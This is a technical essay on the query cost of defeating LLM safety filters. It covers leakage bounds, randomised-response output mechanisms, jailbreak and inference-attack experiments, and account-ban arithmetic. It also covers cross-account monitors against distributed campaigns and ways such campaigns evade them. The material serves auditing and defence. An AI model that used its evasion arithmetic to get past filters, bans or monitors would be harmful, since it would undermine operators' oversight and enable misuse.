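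The extra signals could still help an attacker choose the next request, for example by showing that one wording came closer to success than another. The experiment did not measure this, because it estimated only the information the signals give about whether the current request succeeded.

Part of the inverse relationship would appear even if attackers learned nothing. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the answer shows whether it did. The information about success is then the binary entropy h(p), and the average number of attempts is 1/p. With p = 0.1%, that is 0.011 bits and 1,000 attempts. With p = 3%, it is 0.19 bits and 33 attempts. On a log-log plot, the line through these two points has a slope of −1.2. This can't be the whole explanation, because the measured slopes were closer to −1 and the non-adaptive attacks didn't follow the pattern. Still, a slope near −1 is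 weak evidence that leakage made the attacks faster.

#### The cap on queries

Runs that hadn't succeeded stopped after 2,000 queries, which affects the slowest attacks most. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1%, the true average is 1,000 attempts, but 14% of runs would reach the cap without succeeding. Counting those as 2,000 lowers the average to 865, and leaving them out lowers it to 687. Kaneko and Baldwin don't say which they did. The figure of about a thousand queries for answers alone may therefore be too low. In their conclusion, they write that disclosure cut the median for harmful answers from "thousands" to tens, which is hard to reconcile with both the abstract and the cap.

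Despite these problems, the experiments show that adaptive attackers who saw more signals succeeded with fewer queries. This agrees with the earlier arithmetic on log-probabilities, where one number replaced thousands of samples. The reported drop, from about a thousand queries to a few dozen, is also too large to dismiss. The exact counts are less reliable because they come from particular attacks on models from 2024 and 2025, and the description of the experiments mentions no separate filters around the models. Many current interfaces also withhold the signals that made the attacks faster.

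### What the temperature sweep shows

Kaneko and Baldwin repeated the experiments at temperatures from 1.0 to 0.3, and with the sampling cutoff top_p from 0.95 to 0.5. Averaged over the seven models, less random settings went with lower estimated leakage and more queries. MBZUAI's article therefore suggests that operators who reveal extra signals can compensate with rate limits and less random output.

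Leakage alone does not easily explain the result. If the number of queries depended only on I, changing the temperature would move the points along a single line. Kaneko and Baldwin report that all the points shifted upwards in parallel, so attackers needed more queries at the same estimated leakage. A slope of −1 implies that effort is inversely proportional to leakage, although they describe the increase in effort as exponential.

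Luck is plausibly part of the explanation, because lowering the temperature also removes many of the chance successes that retrying depends on. Researchers could separate luck from learning by comparing, at each temperature, an attacker who uses the responses with one who sends the same requests in a fixed order. Larsen's measurements showed no sign that temperature 0 made a first attempt safer, which is another reason for caution.

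Lowering the temperature helps an operator modestly at best. The sweep didn't include temperature 0, and it doesn't show how much benefit would remain against an attacker who rewords requests to suit the new setting.

### Learning a fact and getting an answer

Even the valid bounds limit only how quickly an attacker can learn a hidden fact. The filter that randomly blocks 95% of attempts leaks nothing to an attacker who already knows how it works, but by the repeat formula, that attacker has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 59 attempts.

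Once a filter without randomness has refused a request, the attacker's error about the hidden fact is zero, but the attacker still has no harmful answer.

Kaneko and Baldwin treat these two problems as one. They define failure as not getting the desired response within k queries, but their theorem concerns the error of a guess about T. The theorem also treats T as fixed before the attack starts, whereas each attempt at a harmful answer has its own outcome. MBZUAI's article draws a similarly unsupported conclusion, that the number of queries multiplied by I limits an attacker's progress. With I defined as the most that any query can leak, the product limits the total information an attacker can collect, but not the chance that an attempt succeeds by luck.

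An attacker can also succeed by chance first and then learn from that success. Suppose there are 100 wordings of a harmful request, of which one gets through 10% of the time and the others never do. An attacker who sees only decisions and picks wordings at random succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average. Until the first success, the attacker learns very little from refusals about which wording works, so a bound on learning would hardly help the operator predict when the first success will happen. Afterwards the attacker knows the right wording, and each further harmful answer takes 10 attempts on average. If the interface returned log-probabilities that distinguished the working wording from the others, the attacker could find it within 100 queries and would then need about 10 more to get the first harmful answer.

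## Setting the noise from a leakage budget

An operator who knows the leakage per query can bound how many queries an attack needs. The operator can also start by setting a budget for how much each query may leak, then add enough randomness to stay within it. Survey researchers developed the basic method, randomised response, in the 1960s, and a 2024 preprint adapted it to language models.

### Randomised response in surveys

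People often refuse to answer embarrassing questions, or lie. Warner (1965), in *Randomized Response*, suggested that more of them would tell the truth if no single answer gave them away. In his method, each person spins a spinner that the interviewer can't see. It points to one of two groups, such as "has evaded tax" and "has not", and the person reports only whether it points to the group they belong to.

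This is equivalent to giving the real answer with probability t and otherwise tossing a fair coin. If a share g of the population belongs to the first group, the expected share of "yes" answers is

t g + (1 − t)/2

The interviewer knows t and can solve for g. If t is 0.5 and 40% say "yes", g is about 30%, but any one "yes" is weak evidence about the person who gave it. For an evenly split population and t = 0.5, Warner calculated that the survey needs about 400 people to match the precision of 100 truthful answers. The sample grows by a factor of 1/t², as the averaging rule predicts.

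*An Improved Randomized Response Strategy* (Mangat, 1994) simplified the method by having people with the embarrassing trait always say "yes", so that only the others use the spinner. A "yes" is still ambiguous, but a "no" shows that the person lacks the trait, which few people mind revealing. With the same spinner, this reduces the sample needed from 400 people to about 167. *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique* (Blair, Imai and Zhou, 2015) found surprisingly few applications of the technique despite such refinements.

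These methods protect people only because the interviewer asks each of them once and so can't average out the noise.

### An attacker who draws inferences

*Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) applies randomised response to a model's replies. Most safety tests assume an attacker who wants the model to produce a forbidden text and either gets it or doesn't. Glukhov and colleagues consider an "inferential adversary", who wants to know something forbidden and can work it out from replies that are each permitted. A fraudster, for instance, could learn a lot from ordinary answers about how people come to trust strangers. A filter that blocks every forbidden text would not stop this attacker.

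To measure the attacker's progress, they compare how strongly the attacker believes in the correct forbidden answer before the attack (b₀) and after it (b₁):

leakage = b₁ log₂(b₁/b₀)

A rise from 10% to 90% in the attacker's confidence in a forbidden answer scores 2.9 bits. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold but scores only 0.03 bits, because the attacker still has little reason to act on the answer. For a randomised mechanism, the score is the average over the possible replies, added up across the forbidden answers if there are several.

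Mutual information averages the same kind of term over all answers, including harmless and wrong ones. Suppose a question has four options that the attacker at first considers equally likely. A reply that convinces the attacker of a wrong option contributes 2 bits to mutual information and nothing to the measure of Glukhov and colleagues. They reason that an operator does not need to prevent such a reply.

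### The mechanism

With probability t, the mechanism releases the model's real reply. Otherwise it returns a safe one, such as an empty text. Let L be the largest average leakage that a single unprotected reply could cause, over every possible request and every starting belief the operator wants to cover. For a budget of ε bits per query, the operator sets

t = ε/L

or t = 1 if L is already below ε. The proof is short. A safe reply leaks nothing and a real one arrives with probability t, so the expected leakage is at most tL = ε.

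The proof fails if the choice between a real and a safe reply depends on the answer. Suppose a filter withholds a reply only when it would confirm the correct option. An attacker who asks about each option in turn learns the answer from the one empty reply. The random draw must therefore not depend on the reply's content, and the delay must not reveal anything either.

Glukhov and colleagues cite Mangat's survey method as their inspiration, but their version gives a different kind of protection. In Mangat's survey, the revealing answer is the harmless "no", whereas in the language-model version it is the forbidden answer itself, and the attacker can see that the reply is real. Mangat's method is also not differentially private in the usual sense, although Glukhov and colleagues call it that. Someone with the trait never says "no", so changing one person's trait can raise the probability of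 a "no" from zero.

An operator could hide this by returning a randomly chosen option instead of empty text. For a four-option question and a budget of 0.02 bits of mutual information, t could then be almost 10%, compared with 1% for empty replies. But the random reply would be wrong about two times in three and, unlike an empty reply, would mislead honest users, who couldn't tell when it was wrong.

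### A four-option question

Suppose the attacker considers all four options equally likely and the model knows the correct one. A real reply raises the attacker's belief from 25% to 100%, so L = log₂ 4 = 2 bits. With ε = 0.02, t is 1%. Under this mechanism, honest users also get a real reply only 1% of the time.

If the leakage adds up, k queries leak at most kε bits. The table shows what this bound allows and what an attacker would achieve by querying repeatedly.

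| Queries | Leakage the guarantee allows | Chance of at least one real reply | Chance that the attacker's best guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 bits | 1% | 26% |
| 10 | 0.2 bits | 10% | 32% |
| 100 | 2 bits | 63% | 73% |
| 300 | 2 bits (all there is) | 95% | 96% |

After 100 queries, the guarantee does not rule out that the attacker knows everything. The true expected leakage is then 1.27 bits, because 37% of attackers have received only empty replies.

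The budget limits only the average leakage, so it allows, for example, a mechanism that reveals nothing on 99 queries in 100 and the complete answer on the other. If a single disclosure would be serious, the operator should set t from the repeat formula instead. To keep the chance of any real reply below 5% over 100 queries, t has to be about 0.05%, and an honest user then gets a real reply to about one query in 1,950.

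### Adding up many queries

Glukhov and colleagues give a composition theorem for attackers who send several queries:

total leakage ≤ kε + R₂ + R₃ + … + R_k

R_j measures how much the j-th reply and the earlier replies reveal about each other once the forbidden answer is known. Suppose one reply contains a secret bit scrambled with a random key, and another contains the key. Neither reply alone leaks anything about the bit, but the two together reveal it, so R₂ is one bit. If the forbidden answer determines every reply, or the replies are independent given that answer, every R_j is zero.

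The theorem holds for mutual information but not for the measure that Glukhov and colleagues use. Suppose A is the correct one of four equally likely options, and the model answers only three separate questions, on whether B, C and D are correct. Each "no" on its own raises the attacker's belief in A from 25% to 33%, which leaks 0.14 bits. The extra terms are zero because the correct option determines every reply. The theorem therefore limits the total to 0.42 bits, but the three replies together rule out every option except A and leak all 2 bits.

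The leakage still exceeds the claimed limit when the average is taken over the replies the attacker expects instead of those the model gives. The limit is then 0.31 bits, but the actual leakage is 0.5 bits. The last step of the proof sums over all possible answers, although the measure counts only forbidden ones.

This affects exactly the attacks the paper is about, in which many weak clues add up to a forbidden answer. The figures in the table still hold, because in those cases a single real reply already reveals everything. To cover attackers who combine clues, an operator should set the budget in mutual information. Each of the three questions then leaks 0.81 bits, so the theorem allows 2.4 bits, which is above the true leakage of 2 bits. The drawback is that this budget also counts replies that convince attackers of something harmless.

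The theorem also covers only queries that the attacker chooses in advance. Glukhov and colleagues justify this by noting that an attacker can use separate conversations, so the mechanism can't take the history into account. But the attacker can read one reply before writing the next query, as the attack in their experiment did. Covering adaptive attackers requires computing L over every belief they could reach during the attack, which makes L larger and t smaller.

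### Finding the worst case

The formula for t requires the worst-case leakage L, and no one knows how to compute it for a real model. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, studied a closely related problem, where a leak is an output that discloses protected content. Checking a single leaking run is easy, but certifying that no prompt leaks with more than a given probability is co-NP^PP-complete for models in general. Computer scientists believe such problems are even harder than NP-complete ones, for which they know no efficient method.

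Such results describe the hardest cases, so an efficient method may still exist for a particular model. Feng and Stiller found efficient methods for some very simple designs, in which a single step combines information from the whole prompt. Certification can become hard with just two such steps, and large language models have many.

Testing a sample of prompts cannot replace L, because the sample can miss every leak. Feng and Stiller planted secrets in models and recorded the reply to each of 4,096 prompts per secret. In 30 combinations of secret and model, at least one prompt produced a leak. A random sample of 256 prompts would have missed every leak in 41% of these combinations, on average. In those cases, an operator who relied on the sample would have put L at zero and released every reply. Even the result of testing every prompt can depend on how the server runs the model. In one of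 48 combinations, processing prompts in batches changed whether the test found any leak.

Overestimating L makes the service less useful but keeps it within budget. If the estimate of L is half the true value, t is twice as large as it should be, and each query can leak up to 2ε.

L also depends on the attacker's starting beliefs, and attackers with mistaken beliefs can learn the most. If an attacker gives the correct option a probability of only 1%, a real reply leaks log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits, even though the question has only four options. The operator then has to lower t from 1% to 0.3%. As the attacker's starting probability for the correct option approaches zero, L grows without limit and t approaches zero. The operator therefore has to choose the lowest starting probability to protect against.

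*A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) describes a related problem with leakage measured after a particular output. The usual definition uses the attacker's belief both to predict what the attacker will do and to set the baseline for judging success. If that belief is wrong, the measure can make a system look safer than it is.

### What honest users lose

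Glukhov and colleagues prove that, if safe replies are worth nothing, the mechanism multiplies the expected usefulness of a reply by t. At t = 1%, honest users and attackers both need 100 attempts on average to get one real reply, and attackers are probably more willing to make them. Storing each decision would stop verbatim retries from working, but 99% of honest requests would never get a real reply.

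Using the mechanism only for risky requests, and releasing all other replies, works only if the operator can recognise every request whose answer would help an attacker, including those that seem innocuous. Varying t with the estimated risk would also reveal that estimate, just as withholding decisions near a boundary does.

A second theorem applies to any mechanism that keeps leakage below ε, however clever. It measures usefulness as the mutual information between the reply and the answer to the honest user's own question. This is at most the sum of

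- ε,
- the uncertainty that would remain about the user's question if the forbidden answer were known, and
- whatever the reply reveals about permitted answers to the forbidden question.

The limit holds for every forbidden question, so the one closest to the user's question matters most. Suppose a pharmacist asks for 10 bits, 2 of which are the forbidden answer, and there are no permitted answers to the forbidden question. With ε = 0.02, the theorem allows at most 8.02 bits. If the pharmacist wants only the forbidden 2 bits, the limit is 0.02 bits, and the operator can help only by establishing who is asking.

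The theorem implies a loss of usefulness only where the two kinds of knowledge overlap, although the paper's abstract calls the trade-off between safety and usefulness inevitable. Most of the loss under randomised response occurs because it withholds permitted information along with the forbidden part. At t = 1%, the pharmacist gets 0.1 bits on average, whereas a mechanism that removed only the forbidden part would deliver 8 bits. Filters and trained refusals are designed to remove information selectively, but they do so without a guarantee.

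### What the experiment measured

Glukhov and colleagues also measured how much attackers learn from a model without the random mechanism, and they report the scores in their preprint, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024). They took multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a public dataset that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, and kept only the 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions that the filter Llama Guard 3 classified as unsafe. The target model was Llama 3.1 70B. Llama Guard checked requests and answers, and a second filter checked for jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards.

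A smaller model acted as the attacker, usually with six queries per question. The experiment compared PAIR, an established jailbreak method, with an attack based on inference from separate answers. The table gives the average leakage with its standard error, and the average number of filter flags per attack.

| Attack | Attacker's model | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Flags per attack, biology / chemistry |
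|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Mistral 7B | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.48 ± 0.10 | 0.34 / 0.30 |
| Inference | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| PAIR | Mistral 7B | 0.43 ± 0.12 | 0.32 ± 0.12 | 1.15 / 2.07 |
| PAIR | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.13 / 0.58 |

The inference attack scored higher in all four comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one (chemistry with Mistral, p = 0.32). It also triggered the filters less often, so an operator who bans accounts after several flags would rarely notice it. The definition doesn't specify the base of the logarithm, so the scores are easiest to interpret relative to each other, but in either common base they all exceed the 0.12 bits that six queries could leak at ε = 0.02.

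The sets of questions were small, and the attacks skipped questions on which the attacker was already nearly certain. The conference version used 744 questions, four target models and more filters, and reports the same ranking, but only in graphs. One target was a version of Llama that the researchers had trained to forget hazardous material. Its accuracy on WMDP had fallen from 66% to 38%, but the inference attack remained about as effective.

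Neither version tests the random mechanism. Nobody appears to have published a test of it on a deployed model since, so the only evidence for it is the proofs.

### Why more varied sampling can leak more

Randomised response lowers leakage by adding randomness, but in Kaneko and Baldwin's temperature sweep, leakage was higher when sampling was more random. Both can be true because the randomness enters at different points.

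Randomised response acts on a finished reply. By the data processing inequality, processing a reply without further access to the secret cannot increase what the reply reveals about it. Sampling acts earlier, when the reply could still be a refusal or an answer, so it can change whether the reply contains the secret.

Kaneko and Baldwin's definition of a response assumes that the model's internal randomness is independent of what the attacker wants to know. Ordinary sampling also meets this condition, so independence alone isn't enough.

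In the earlier example, the logit of "Sorry" exceeds that of "Sure" by 3. Suppose "Sorry" always leads to a refusal that reveals nothing, and "Sure" leads to the correct one of four equally likely options.

| Temperature | Chance of "Sure" | Expected leakage if "Sorry" leads by 3 | Expected leakage if "Sure" leads by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.25% | 0.005 bits | 1.995 bits |
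| 1 | 4.7% | 0.09 bits | 1.91 bits |
| 2 | 18% | 0.36 bits | 1.64 bits |

The second column applies when "Sorry" leads. Raising the temperature then increases leakage because it produces answers in place of refusals. When "Sure" leads, raising the temperature reduces leakage. A model with good safety training refuses most harmful requests at temperature 0, so raising the temperature probably increases leakage overall across a set of such requests, which is consistent with the sweep. In their conference paper, Glukhov and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for every model. They cite earlier findings that high temperatures can weaken a model's safeguards, because the resulting text differs from what the safety training covered.

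An operator who wants noise should therefore add it after the model and filters have finished, and choose the temperature separately by measuring how often harmful answers get through. When "Sorry" leads by 3 at temperature 1, releasing only 1% of finished replies lowers the chance of a harmful answer from 4.7% to 0.047% per query.

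## Judging whether a bound describes a realistic threat

A number of queries can be correct and still describe no danger, because the danger also depends on what the attacker wants, how the service runs and what accounts cost. An auditor can check this with five questions:

1. Would the hidden quantity help an attacker?
2. Do the assumptions behind the number hold for the running system?
3. Is the number a lower bound, which no real attack may come close to, or the cost of an attack that someone has carried out?
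4. Can an attacker afford that many queries?
5. Is there an easier way to get the same thing?

The order saves work. If the hidden quantity is useless to an attacker, nobody needs to estimate what it costs to learn.

### What the attacker would gain

A leak is harmless, however few queries it takes, if an attacker who was simply given the hidden quantity could do nothing new with it. For example, the width of a model's internal vector, which researchers recovered through OpenAI's interface in 2024, interests competitors but doesn't help anyone get past a refusal. Knowing which of two filters blocked a request helps an attacker a little, because it shortens the search for a wording that passes, and knowing exactly where a threshold lies may be all the attacker needs.

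Auditors can also make the opposite mistake and calculate a bound for learning more than the attacker needs. For example, the minimum of 2,550 queries was for learning a filter's whole boundary, which nobody needs to get a single harmful answer. The auditor should therefore write down the harmful act first, then the least an attacker has to know to carry it out, and calculate the bound for learning only that much.

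### Where the assumptions can fail

The bounds usually assume independent responses, a system that stays the same and noise of a known size. A wrong assumption is harmless in a lower bound if it favours the attacker. Gaikwad assumes that the attacker knows the filter's response rule and that the operator can't change it once the queries start. Real attackers often know less and operators can react, so both assumptions favour the attacker. But Gaikwad counts an attack as successful only if it works with probability at least 2/3, and an attacker who accepts a 10% chance might need fewer queries.

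Averaging can be much less effective when responses aren't independent. In the earlier timing example, the attacker looks for a difference of 20 milliseconds in noise with a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds. Suppose 1% of the variance comes from a server load that is the same for every query in an hour. That part has a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds and averaging can't remove it, so the error probability δ never falls below 31% within the hour. But an attacker who can alternate between the request under study and a reference request cancels most of the shared load, so an operator shouldn't rely on it for protection.

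The size of the noise matters even more, because the number of queries needed grows with its square. An auditor who measures 200 milliseconds of noise over a home connection will calculate that an attack needs about 1,100 queries. An attacker who rents a machine near the server and sees only 50 milliseconds of noise needs about 70.

Changes to the system limit how long an attacker can collect data. At 1,000 queries a day, an attack that takes 100,000 queries lasts 100 days. If the operator retrains the filter every month, the attacker gets at most about 30,000 queries against any one version. The new filter probably agrees with the old one on most requests, though, so some of the attacker's earlier data is still useful.

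### Lower bounds and working attacks

What follows from a number depends on which kind it is.

| Kind of number | Above what an attacker can afford | Below what an attacker can afford |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for every attack | This way of learning the quantity is closed while the assumptions hold | Nothing follows, since no attack may come near the bound |
| Cost of a working attack | This attack costs too much, but a better one may not | The threat is real |

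For the flag that is right 60% of the time, the lower bound is 40 queries, and a majority vote takes 133.

Some published results belong in neither row. A growth rate without constants, such as Gaikwad's worst-case rates, shows how effort changes with problem size but doesn't give an actual count. The log₂(1/δ)/I formula isn't a valid lower bound for yes-or-no facts, and a cap on average leakage doesn't rule out one complete disclosure.

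*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a February 2026 post from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a working attack on deployed filters. The attack defeated the filters of two leading companies using only yes-or-no feedback, but many of its requests were flagged. The institute's test accounts were exempt from bans, and it expects that repeated flags would get an ordinary account banned. Whether the attack is a realistic threat therefore depends largely on how many accounts an attacker can get.

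### Building a query budget

Attackers can usually afford the queries. Sending 100,000 short requests that are all refused costs about $410, based on the earlier calculation of about 0.4 cents each. Answered requests cost more because the sender also pays for the output, but the total is still small for a determined attacker.

Flags and bans are more effective. Suppose an attack takes 100,000 queries, the filters flag half of them, and the operator bans an account after 20 flags. Each account then lasts about 40 queries, and

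accounts = queries × share flagged / flags before a ban = 100,000 × 0.5 / 20 = 2,500

The limit of 20 is an assumption, and operators have good reason not to publish the real one. The result depends heavily on the share of queries that the filters flag:

| Share of queries flagged | Queries per account | Accounts for 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 20 | 4,950 |
| 50% | 40 | 2,500 |
| 5% | 400 | 250 |
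| 0.1% | 20,000 | 5 |

The last row is the rate at which Cunningham and colleagues set one of their filters to flag ordinary conversations. At that rate, a person would take years to collect 20 flags, but a company that sends 10,000 requests a day would collect them in two days. The operator therefore has to count flags relative to traffic or let them expire, and either choice helps attackers. If flags expire after 30 days, an attacker can stop using each account at 19 flags and return a month later. An attacker who spreads the 100,000 queries over a year would need about 220 accounts instead of 2,500.

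Rate limits matter a great deal when few queries are flagged, because they determine how long the attack takes. With five accounts limited to 1,000 queries a day each, 100,000 queries take 20 days. The limits hardly matter if an account lasts only 40 queries.

### How many accounts attackers have had

Some organisations can obtain thousands of accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their own models on Claude's answers. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or about 670 per account. One proxy service, which resells access, ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, eight times as many as the worked example requires. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

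Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gives larger figures. It attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. After Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. In another case, Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days, or about 56 requests per account, which is not far from the 40 in the worked example.

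These are one company's accusations against its competitors, and they concern requests that mostly looked ordinary. An account that stays open for 670 exchanges evidently isn't being flagged in half of them. The figures are evidence that a well-funded organisation can obtain 2,500 accounts, but not that anyone has used that many to map a filter. Needing that many would be a serious obstacle for one person with one credit card.

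Stolen credentials make the calculation less reassuring. Anthropic's September report describes an attacker who used a stolen key for about three weeks. An attacker with a stolen key doesn't have to register an account and inherits an honest customer's history, and banning the key also cuts off that customer.

### Monitoring across queries and accounts

A filter that checks one conversation at a time misses patterns that span several conversations. An operator can easily spot repeated near-copies of a refused request in one account's history. If an attacker sends each copy from a different account, every history looks almost empty, and the operator has to compare accounts to find the copies.

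Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that does this for cyberattacks divided among several accounts. A conventional monitor, which sees one conversation at a time, caught these divided attacks only about a fifth as often as earlier attacks. The new one works in four steps:

1. It gives each request a suspicion score, as a conventional monitor does.
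2. It turns the request into a list of numbers that places similar texts close together.
3. It adds the request to a group of similar requests from all accounts.
4. If a request is suspicious enough, or its group has accumulated enough evidence, a language model reads the related excerpts and decides whether to refuse.

Brown and colleagues mixed attacks into simulated traffic. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

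| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75% | 2.7% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.5% |

According to Brown and colleagues, the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. In these figures, the gap stays about the same, but both monitors catch fewer campaigns. Real services have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. At a million conversations a day, a false-alarm rate of 1.5% would cause refusals in 15,000 harmless ones, so an operator would need to set a much lower rate and would catch fewer attacks.

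The monitor added almost no delay for about 99% of requests. The rest waited for the language model's review, and that delay gives senders the same kind of timing signal as a two-stage filter.

#### When coordinated accounts stand out

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, examines what an operator can detect from query text alone, when payment and network data no longer link the accounts. The campaigns in this study aim to copy a model's abilities instead of probing a filter, so refusals give the operator no extra evidence. Khilar inserted 50 cooperating accounts into real weeks of WildChat traffic. Each account sent about as many queries as an ordinary user, for a total of 1,640 a week.

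On 17 weeks not used to design the monitor, three versions of it caught straightforward campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2% of the weeks without a campaign. In earlier tests, monitors that checked each account separately had caught almost nothing.

The repeat formula also applies to false alarms. At 2% a week, the chance of at least one false alarm in 16 weeks is 1 − 0.98^16, or 28%, and Khilar observed a rate of about a quarter. Honest customers can also trigger the monitor. Groups of 3 or 10 accounts that ran a standard set of maths problems, as a company might when comparing models, set off one version of the monitor in nearly 90% of weeks.

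Khilar's main argument is that a campaign is visible only if it stands out more than the most unusual group of ordinary users. Suppose that in 20% of weeks some honest group, such as a class with the same homework, behaves exactly as the campaign would. In those weeks the monitor raises an alarm as often as it would for the campaign. If false alarms may occur in only 1% of weeks, the monitor can catch the campaign at most 1%/20% = 5% of the time. Campaigns could be this hard to detect if they forward real customers' requests.

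If some difference remains, the operator can collect evidence over time, just as an attacker does. With a KL divergence of D per week between the monitor's scores with and without a campaign, and a false-alarm probability of α, the best method needs on average about

ln(1/α) / D weeks

For D = 0.5 nats and α = 1%, the time is about nine weeks. An attacker who halves D doubles this time and may finish the attack before it has passed.

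A campaign is harder still to detect when its accounts are a small share of those under observation. In Khilar's main tests, the campaign's 50 accounts made up 14% to 50% of the total. At 2.5% or below, no version both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms low. The 2,500 accounts in the worked example would be only 0.25% of a service with a million accounts, so query text alone would probably not reveal them, though this evidence comes from a single preprint and one public collection of chats.

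Monitoring works better alongside other clues. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, for example from shared payment details, Khilar's method found 96% to 100% of all the campaign's accounts, although this test assumed that the operator knew the campaign's size. Evasion also reduced what a campaign gained. When Khilar trained a small model on what each campaign had collected, the campaigns that escaped every monitor produced at most 42% of the improvement that an easily detected one did.

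#### Random slowdowns as a test

Khilar also proposes using randomness to the operator's advantage. The operator slows a suspicious group of accounts during randomly chosen periods and checks whether other accounts take over the work then. The attacker can't predict the periods, and the operator can calculate the chance of a coincidence from the random draws alone, whatever else changes in the traffic. In simulations, this caught every campaign that moved its work to other accounts. But it also raised an alarm 82% to 98% of the time for an honest team that switches to a spare account when one is slow. A test of twelve weekly periods takes about three months, and the slowdowns hurt any honest user in the group.

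#### The cost to privacy

All of these methods require the operator to keep and compare the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong. In Brown and colleagues' monitor, a language model judging one person's request may read excerpts from other people's. Khilar warns that pooling everyone's queries can open new side channels, since one user's treatment then depends on what others have sent. Keeping the data only briefly reduces both problems but makes a slow campaign harder to detect. An alarm is weak grounds for an automatic ban, and Khilar recommends that a person review each case first.

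### What developers do about accounts

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes repeated attempts in the threat, along with harmless-looking steps combined across sessions and accounts. For biological and chemical misuse, OpenAI relies on "refusals, blocks, and bans" to slow attackers. It also measures resistance to jailbreaks by the number of attempts, and the model passes only if every attempt fails. An auditor can compare such results directly with a query budget.

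The model refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. This breaks the assumption that the system is unchanged, which helps the operator because an attacker using such an account learns about a different refusal boundary from the one that applies to other accounts. However, an attacker who sends the same request from two accounts may discover which one OpenAI has marked as higher risk.

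OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* lists further steps: disabling an account, banning the same user's other accounts and trying to stop the user from opening new ones. Linking accounts considerably reduces the number of queries an attacker can make with each one. If the operator can link an attacker's accounts in groups of ten and adds up their flags, each group gets 40 queries in total. The 100,000 queries then take 25,000 accounts, slightly more than the total Anthropic counted across the three campaigns in its February statement.

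Anthropic has built tools to detect coordinated accounts and tightened its checks on educational, security-research and start-up accounts, which it says fraudsters exploited most. It argues in its September report that safe access to sensitive biology will require evidence of who the user is, and that the company must keep some data to recognise misuse. OpenAI also talks about balancing safety with privacy.

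### Easier routes

An attacker has no reason to send 100,000 queries to get past a filter if another model will give the same answer without one. To test this, the auditor can put the harmful requests to the best open-weight models, which anyone can run without filters, and have an expert compare their answers with those the operator's model gives when unfiltered. If the open-weight answers are equally useful, a stronger filter does little to prevent that harm, though the operator may still want one for legal reasons. If they are clearly worse, the filter is withholding help that the attacker can't get from those models.

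Attackers combine providers. Anthropic's September report lists "multi-model fallback" among the ways state-linked researchers get around its controls. The term presumably means switching to another model when one refuses. The comparison also goes out of date, because copying a model can itself give attackers an easier route. Anthropic argues that models trained on Claude's answers are unlikely to keep its safeguards.

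### Three cases

#### A public chatbot with sampled refusals

Suppose a chatbot has no separate filters and answers a certain harmful request with probability p = 1%. An attacker can repeat the request without learning any hidden quantity, so a bound on leakage is irrelevant. By the repeat formula, 299 attempts give a 95% chance of success, and they cost little more than a dollar.

The operator's best response depends on whether refusals count as flags. If they don't, an attacker can make all 299 attempts from one account. If 20 refusals lead to a ban, an attacker with one account has only an 18% chance of success before the ban, and making 299 attempts takes about 15 accounts. Counting refusals also puts honest users at risk of a ban, especially those who work on sensitive subjects.

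Even so, this may not be a serious threat, because sampled refusals vary most on borderline requests, which an open-weight model will often answer anyway. If it does, the operator has little reason to accept the false bans.

#### An interface that returns log-probabilities

Here the hidden quantity is useful to an attacker because it guides the search for a better wording, and the bound's assumptions hold unusually well because the attacker doesn't need to average. There is also a working attack. Kaneko and Baldwin's adaptive attackers needed about a hundred queries, compared with about a thousand when they saw only answers. If nearly every query leads to a flag and 20 flags lead to a ban, the attacker would need about 5 accounts instead of 50.

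Both numbers are feasible for an attacker, so bans won't solve the problem, and withdrawing log-probabilities slows the attack but doesn't stop it. A separate filter helps more, because the model's log-probabilities reveal nothing about it.

The threat is more limited in practice because OpenAI returns no log-probabilities for its strongest models, and an open-weight model may match the older OpenAI models that still offer log-probabilities. If an operator offers log-probabilities on a model with more dangerous knowledge, the auditor has to repeat the assessment.

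#### A filter against catastrophic misuse

The operator of a filter that guards against mass-casualty weapons should assume a far larger query budget. A network of 20,000 accounts that each last 40 queries can send 800,000 queries. If each had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of getting through, at least one would almost certainly succeed.

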